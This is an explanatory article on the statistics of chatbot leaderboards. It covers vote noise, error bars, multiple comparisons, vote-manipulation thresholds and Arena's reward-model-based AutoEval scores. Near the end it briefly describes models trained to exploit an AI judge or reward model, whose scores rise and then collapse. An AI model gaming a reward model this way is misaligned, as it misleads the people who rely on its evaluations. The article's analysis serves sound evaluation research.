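The adjusted ranking may not be better. Bold text may sway voters regardless of content, but better models may also organize their answers better, and longer answers may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The formatting-controlled ranking agreed slightly less with each benchmark than the raw ranking did, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and testing the effect of formatting by varying it at random while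 keeping the content the same.

Style control therefore changes what the rating measures rather than reducing its noise. The raw rating describes which answers people chose, and the adjusted one estimates which they would have chosen if the answers had looked alike. The difference matters for Meta's customized Llama 4 Maverick. In the statement Willison quotes, the arena said it was releasing more than 2,000 of that model's battles for public review.

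### Careless votes

Some visitors vote without reading the responses. If a fraction r of all votes are random, an expected score of p becomes (1 − r)p + r/2, which is closer to one half. With 10% random votes, a true gap of 100 points shrinks to about 90, and a gap of 400 points to about 327. All the ratings move closer together, but with enough votes the order stays the same.

Ties and random wins and losses all shrink rating gaps, but only ties also reduce the standard error. An arena with 10% random votes therefore needs about 23% more votes to separate two closely matched models as well as an arena with none.

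When answers are placed at random, a voter who always picks the left one adds only noise, as a careless voter would. Liu and colleagues found an AI judge that chose whichever answer came first more than 99% of the time when it saw the same two answers in both orders. They calculate that a judge who picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time appears only about 36% as sensitive to quality as it really is, even if every pair is shown in both orders.

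Random votes can also change the order when data is limited. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, gave random labels to 10% of the votes in the 55,000-vote dataset and followed three models. One rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. Together the three appeared in less than 10% of the battles. At that sample size, replacing a tenth of a model's votes typically moves its rating by about 4 points through chance alone, which can move it several places where ratings are close. The share of real votes that are careless is unknown.

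Careless votes are hard to filter out because careful voters disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated students to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students' agreement was often close to chance. Their disagreement correctly reflects that the answers are about equally good, so it isn't an error in the ratings. Zhao and colleagues suggest judging voters by how they rank models over many votes, where careful people tend to agree more.

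### How few votes can change first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top model. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the lead, drops the most influential ones, and refits the ratings to confirm that the order has changed. It may miss smaller sets whose removal would also change the top model.

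| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, and the two decisive votes were losses by one of them to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such a loss has almost twice the influence of a loss to an equally rated model, because the expected and actual scores differ by nearly 1 instead of 0.5.

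The result is less alarming than it sounds because the two models were practically tied, which an ordinary confidence interval would have shown. If each GPT-4 version had 5,000 votes, removing two upsets would change the gap between them by only about 0.3 points, while the gap's standard error would be about 7.

In a large dataset, removing a small percentage of votes is also normally enough to reverse a narrow lead. Against equal opponents, removing one vote moves a rating by about 2s/n, and the standard error is 2s/√n, so it takes about √n removals to move the rating by one standard error. If two models have n votes each and the lead is barely statistically significant, removing about 2.8√n well-chosen votes reverses it. That is 88 votes, or 4.4% of their combined total, if each model has 1,000 votes, and 877 votes, or 0.4%, if each has 100,000. The percentage is even smaller if the total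 includes battles between other models.

The test is more informative when a ranking shows a clear winner. Huang and colleagues also applied it to ranks based on confidence intervals. In some arenas, the leader was ahead by a barely significant margin, and removing a small fraction of the votes meant it was no longer alone in first place.

A ranking that holds up when single votes are dropped may still be unreliable. MT-bench was the most robust AI dataset in this test, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert voters and carefully written questions. But it has only 80 questions and six models, with about 42 human votes per question, and each model appears in about 14 of those votes. If votes on the same question had a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the variance would be 65% larger than for independent votes. Resampling whole questions would reveal this extra variance, which dropping single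 votes cannot do.

### Directed votes and the operators' defenses

Dishonest votes do more damage than careless ones because they all push in the same direction. If 10% of the votes on a model are random, it still ties with an equal opponent on average. If 2% always favor the model, its rating rises by about 7 points, as much as the lead at the top of Arena in November 2026. The standard error barely changes, and collecting more votes does not help if the dishonest share stays the same.

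About √n directed votes will raise the rating of a model with n votes by one standard error, so a model with 10,000 votes needs about 100. Published estimates of the number needed to change the top of the ranking are of a similar order. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that altering the ranking in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena took roughly a thousand votes.

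The researchers who ran that simulation worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defenses, which they estimate make manipulation substantially more expensive. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, this system compares each user's votes with past voting patterns. It could therefore remove honest people with unusual tastes, which would make voters look more alike than they are.

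Outsiders can't easily check how well the filters work. Arena's April 2026 policy does not describe how it screens votes, and Singh and colleagues note that the data they received had already been filtered, which makes manipulation hard to study. Publishing the exact rules would help people get around them, but Arena could still publish how many votes each filter removes and how much the ratings change as a result.

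Limiting how many votes per person count toward each model's rating would make manipulation harder and reduce the error from correlated votes. Arena's FAQ instead encourages people to vote as much as they like, on the grounds that every vote makes the leaderboard more reliable. If ρ is 0.05, a person's first vote on a model counts as one independent vote, but the 40 votes from the 11th to the 50th together add only about as much as 7.6 independent votes.

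## Deciding whether one model really beats another

If model A is 10 points ahead of model B in a published ranking, and each has 10,000 votes, a reader can judge whether A is really better by dividing the gap by its standard error. That standard error should account for dependence between votes and for drift, as well as for chance. The judgment also depends on how the two models were selected and how many other pairs the reader looked at before choosing this one.

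### The error of a difference

The calculation starts from the two ratings' standard errors and their covariance:

variance of the gap = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × covariance

Subtracting the covariance accounts for errors that the two ratings share, which cancel in the gap.

The 347/√n formula gives each rating a standard error of 3.5 points after 10,000 votes. If the two ratings have no covariance, the standard error of the gap between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. Assuming no covariance is a good approximation for two new models in a large arena. If M equally strong models all meet equally often, the exact variance of the gap is (M − 1)/M times the sum of the two variances, which is 0.2% lower than the sum with 427 models and half the sum with two.

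The covariance matters more for older models on Arena, which probably share some error. Suppose two of them each have a standard error of 2.5 points, made up of 2 points of shared error and 1.5 of their own. Ignoring the covariance gives the gap a standard error of 3.5 points, but the correct figure is 2.1.

Each model's standard error also depends on which point on the rating scale the fit holds fixed, but the standard error of the gap between two models does not. So anyone with the votes should compute the gap's standard error from the full covariance matrix, as Neuhof and Benjamini did with a version of Arena's software.

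### An error budget for a 10-point gap

Sampling error alone gives the 10-point gap a ratio of 2.0, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The two other entries in the budget are assumptions:

| Errors included | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sampling only | 4.9 points | 2.0 |
| Variance multiplied by 1.5 for dependent votes (assumed) | 6.0 points | 1.7 |
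| Plus independent drift of 3 points in each model (assumed) | 7.4 points | 1.4 |

Votes in groups of eleven would produce a multiplier of 1.5 if their correlation were 0.05. The drift allowance treats each model's unknown change as a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, which adds 2 × 3² = 18 squared points to the variance. Drift that moves both models equally cancels out. An allowance makes most sense when the two models' votes come from different times, such as before and after Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026.

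The gap only just passes when sampling error is the only error counted, so either assumption alone is enough to change the conclusion. Without drift, any multiplier above 1.08 brings the ratio below 1.96. Without the multiplier, about 1 point of drift per model does the same, and 3 points bring the ratio down to 1.5.

With 40,000 votes per model, the verdict depends mainly on drift. The ratio is 1.9 when both the drift and the multiplier are included. Removing only the multiplier raises it to 2.0, while removing only the drift raises it to 3.3. More votes reduce the sampling error, even if the votes are somewhat dependent, but they do not reduce the drift.

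The budget is also valid only if nobody chose A for its high score. If A is the highest-scoring of ten equally good private variants with 10,000 votes each, its rating is about 5 points too high on average, which is half the gap. In that case, only votes cast after the choice give a fair comparison.

With a ratio of 1.4, A is still probably the better model. The chance is 91% if all gaps were equally plausible beforehand, and 86% if true gaps between such models have a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone choosing between the two at the same price should take A, but the evidence is too weak for a company to announce that its model has won.

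The same calculation applies to the 7-point lead at the top of Arena in November 2026. Shortly before, Arena had listed the top two models with intervals of ±10 and ±5, so the gap between them had a standard error of 5.7 points. If the intervals were still about that wide, the lead was 1.2 times its standard error, before any allowance for dependence or drift.

### Overlapping intervals

Many readers check whether the two models' 95% intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference between the ratings. If the ratings have independent errors and each has a standard error of 3 points, each interval extends 5.9 points either way, so the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 11.8 points. The standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so testing the difference requires a gap of only 8.3 points.

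Requiring two models' confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict because it adds the two errors as if A's rating were too high and B's too low by the full margin at once. Independent errors rarely do that, and it is their variances that add, not their standard errors. When two models are equally good, a test of the difference has a 5% chance of finding one better, but 95% intervals of equal width have only a 0.6% chance of not overlapping. If the two errors are positively correlated, the overlap check is stricter still.

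The opposite mistake is to check whether B's rating falls outside A's interval. That requires a gap of only 5.9 points, and the ratings of two equally good models would differ by more than that 17% of the time.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena uses interval overlap to compute each model's "rank spread", the range of ranks the model could have. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap.

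Under this definition, two models can be tied even when their intervals do not overlap. In the ranking from shortly before mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1526 ± 10 points and a rank spread of 1 to 3. Anthropic's highest-rated model had 1507 ± 6 and a spread of 3 to 10. Their intervals do not overlap, and the 19-point gap is 3.2 times its standard error. But both spreads include rank 3, so the models are tied by Arena's rule.

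Rank spreads are still a useful summary, since they show at a glance that Carbon's first place was not secure. For comparing two particular models, the rating gap and its standard error are more informative.

### Allowing for many comparisons

A 5% error rate applies to one comparison chosen in advance. With 427 models, there are 90,951 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 4,500 of those pairs would still appear different at the 5% level.

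The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The table applies it to the standard error of 4.9 points from the example:

| Comparisons | Required ratio | Required gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 1.96 | 9.6 points |
| One model against 9 others | 2.77 | 13.6 points |
| One model against 426 others | 3.85 | 18.9 points |
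| All pairs of 427 models | 5.0 | 24.6 points |

A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison the reader would have been willing to report. A developer who decided beforehand to compare a new model with its predecessor needs no correction, but someone who searches the ranking for an interesting gap needs one even if they report only that gap.

When two intervals of equal width don't overlap, the ratio of the rating gap to its standard error is at least 2.77, the same as the cutoff for nine comparisons. Arena's overlap rule therefore roughly corrects for multiple comparisons, but the size of the correction doesn't depend on how many models are on the list.

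Neuhof and Benjamini computed a range of ranks for each model by testing which other models were clearly better and which were clearly worse. They corrected for multiple comparisons with Holm's procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the strictest limit, 1/K of the allowed error rate for K comparisons. The limit for the next p-value is 1/(K − 1) of that rate, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for each model's range, provided that the individual p-values are valid.

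The method was applied to 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each in LMArena's 140,000-vote dataset. Its rank ranges matched Arena's rank spreads for 23 models and were wider for 21, usually by one or two ranks. The largest change was for Claude Sonnet 4, whose range widened from 27–32 to 25–35.

One range, that of last-place Magistral-medium, narrowed from 43–45 to 44–45. Its interval overlapped slightly with that of the model in 43rd place, but the 19.6-point gap between them was about 2.4 times its standard error. Holm's procedure had already separated Magistral-medium from almost every other model, so the limit for the remaining comparisons was loose enough for this gap to pass.

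Refitting the ratings on many bootstrap samples and recording each model's range of ranks works badly when models are equally good. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when models were tied, compared with 98% for the corrected ranges. Equally good models share a set of possible ranks, but by chance the original votes favor some of those ranks. The bootstrap samples are drawn from the same votes, so they tend to favor the same ranks and leave out others.

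### How many votes a gap requires

An arena that wants to detect a given gap can work out the required votes in advance. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test should detect a real gap of that size four times out of five. With equal opponents and no ties, the number of votes per model is

n = 8s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap²

The 1.96 is the test's cutoff, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%.

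| True gap | Sampling error only | With the 1.5 multiplier | With the multiplier and 3 points of drift per model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 75,800 votes | 113,700 votes | Impossible |
| 10 points | 18,900 votes | 28,400 votes | Impossible |
| 20 points | 4,700 votes | 7,100 votes | 11,000 votes |

The 10,000 votes in the example were too few. Even if sampling were the only source of error, a test based on them would detect a true 10-point gap only 53% of the time.

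With drift of 3 points per model, no number of votes can give 80% power for gaps below about 12 points. To detect smaller gaps reliably, an arena would have to collect the votes for both models over the same period, so that most of the drift affects both equally.

If only two models matter, having them battle each other takes a quarter as many votes as having each battle other models. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 9,500 direct battles, compared with a total of about 38,000 battles against other models.

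### Small arenas

Small arenas can usually separate good models from bad ones, but not models ranked next to each other. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents compete in pairs. One agent adds a feature to a software project and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the code without being told about the bug, and wins if its revised version passes all the tests. The tournament had 50 matches of 30 turns each. Each of the 11 entrants was a model combined with the software that runs it as an agent.

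GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI came first, but its 95% range of ranks was 1 to 5. The entrants in third to sixth place all had ranges of 1 to 7, and no two adjacent entrants were distinguishable at the 95% level. The ranking does separate the leader from the bottom four, whose 95% ranges included no rank better than 7.

With ten matches per entrant, the gap between two ratings would have a standard error of about 150 Elo points, even if the opponents were evenly matched. The gap between first and second was 63 points, less than half the standard error.

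The intervals came from resampling the 50 matches. The leader drew one match, lost one and won the rest. About 13% of resamples omit both the draw and the loss, and an agent that wins every match has no finite Bradley–Terry rating. The upper end of the leader's interval, about 1,650 points above the average entrant, therefore depends more on the fitting software than on the agent's strength.

Minn and colleagues also fitted the ratings to all 1,500 turns instead of the 50 match results. They resampled whole tasks, because several opponents faced the same task and their results were correlated. This fit used thirty times as many results but did not settle the order. The ranges of ranks for the leading entrants became wider, and GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI dropped to fourth.

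Nemotron 3 Ultra's results show why resampling by task matters. It won ten turns as the author of a task, and nine of those wins came from a single task. Treating those nine wins as independent would greatly overstate how much we know about its ability to write difficult tasks.

SciArena has more votes but spreads them over more models. Researchers use it to compare answers to questions about scientific literature (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 it had 20,832 votes across 47 models. OpenAI's o3 led with 1151 points from 1,076 battles, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1126 points from 341 battles.

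The simple formula gives that 25-point gap a standard error of about 22 points and a ratio of 1.2. Most of the error comes from the runner-up's 341 battles, so more battles for o3 would hardly reduce it. o3's 80-point lead over Claude Opus 4, in sixth place, has a ratio of 5.7.

SciArena computes its intervals from 100 bootstrap samples. That is rather few, because each end of a 95% interval then depends on the two or three most extreme fits. Chance in the resampling alone can easily shift an endpoint by a quarter of a standard error. A thousand samples would reduce this to less than a tenth of a standard error.

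SciArena counts every vote twice so that it can split each tie into one win for each model. The bootstrap has to draw from the original votes, because drawing from the duplicated list treats each vote as two independent votes. With SciArena's 11% ties, this mistake would make the standard errors about a quarter too small.

A large arena's category rankings can have the same problem as a small arena. In one category, Arena listed the leader at 1564 ± 25, from only 605 votes, and the runner-up at 1545 ± 12. The 19-point gap is about 1.3 times its standard error.

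### Scores from a reward model

People are most interested in a model's rating when the model is new and has few votes. On July 30, 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which gives a model a provisional score within hours. The score comes from a reward model, an AI model trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people prefer.

Arena says it takes real prompts from its site, each with another model's answer, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's answer. Arena then runs its usual fit, using these probabilities in place of human votes on the new model, together with real votes on the other models. It calls the result an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

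AutoEval can make sampling error very small because Arena can use as many prompts as it likes, but it may also introduce bias. If the reward model overrates a certain style, every model with that style scores too high, and adding prompts does not correct this. A standard error computed from the predicted votes would not include this bias.

Arena tested the method on models released after the reward model's training data ended in April 2026. The AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes, but a high correlation is easy to get when the models differ widely. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 60 points, errors of about 12 points would still allow a correlation of 0.98.

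Across more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better model in a pair over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. If the accuracy is about 90% for gaps just above 10 points, the typical error of an AutoEval gap is around 8 points, some of which is noise in the human ratings used for comparison. AutoEval would then be about as precise as 4,000 human votes per model, which is more than the 1,000 Arena requires for a listing but fewer than the 10,000 in the example.

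This estimate applies to models similar to those in the test. Arena acknowledges that preferences drift and that the reward model has to keep up with new models. Developers can also train their models to score well with a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a writing model trained with an AI judge peaked at 803 points according to a separate AI evaluator, then fell to 501 as training continued. The judges that best predicted preferences on existing stories were often not the best to train with. A model trained on arena votes could learn to exploit the same weaknesses that AutoEval's reward model has.

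Ordinary chatbots would be a worse substitute for voters. The best AI judge on SciArena agreed with the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time, while a second expert agreed 82% of the time in a sample. Random disagreement would only shrink the rating gaps, but some of the disagreement is systematic. Arena (2026) found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Arena's reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading AI models, but accuracy on single votes does not show whether its errors favor particular developers.

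An AutoEval score is a good basis for deciding which models to test further, but human votes are still necessary for a close decision between two models.

### Checking the error bars themselves

An arena that has its complete log doesn't have to guess the multiplier and the drift allowance. It can split the votes into two halves, fit each half separately, and check whether the ratings differ by more than expected from their standard errors.

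For a model with 10,000 votes, the rating from each half of the votes has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the two ratings should typically differ by 6.9 points. The arena subtracts the average difference across all models from each model's difference. As in the monthly test for drift, it then divides each result by its standard error, squares it, and averages the squares across models. If the error bars are right, this average is about 1. An average of 1.5 means the variances should be 1.5 times as large, which is the multiplier assumed in the error budget.

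With 50 models, chance moves this average by about 0.2 in either direction. A result of 1.5 would be fairly clear evidence that the published intervals are too narrow, but 1.2 would not.

How the arena splits the votes determines which errors the check can find. Splitting individual votes at random would miss dependence between votes from the same user, because each user's votes would end up in both halves and their preferences would largely cancel out. To measure that dependence, the arena should keep all of a user's votes in the same half. It can detect disturbances that affect everyone for a few days by putting odd weeks in one half and even weeks in the other.

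Comparing the first half of the period with the second reveals drift. If ratings differ greatly between the halves but not between odd and even weeks, the models' true ratings have probably moved. If a rating changes steadily and votes are spread evenly over time, the difference between the halves also equals how far the full fit lags behind the current rating. Excess differences of about 3 points would justify the drift allowance in the example.

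Outsiders can do a weaker version of this check with the leaderboard history that Arena released in April 2026. Successive ratings share most of their votes, so their standard errors cannot simply be combined as if they were independent. If a model's total rises from m votes to n, its rating should typically change by

2s × √(1/m − 1/n)

which is 3.5 points for an increase from 5,000 to 10,000 votes. The comparison should avoid dates when Arena changed its method or added a new source of votes.

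An arena could also check its standard errors by entering the same model under two names, as Singh and colleagues did with one model. The overlapping intervals that Arena pointed to in that case are weak evidence that the standard errors are right, because two ratings will usually agree to within their intervals even if the standard errors are 30% too small. Testing 20 pairs would provide stronger evidence. If the standard errors were 30% too small, the square of each pair's rating difference divided by its standard error would average about 2 instead of 1, and chance would rarely produce an average that high.
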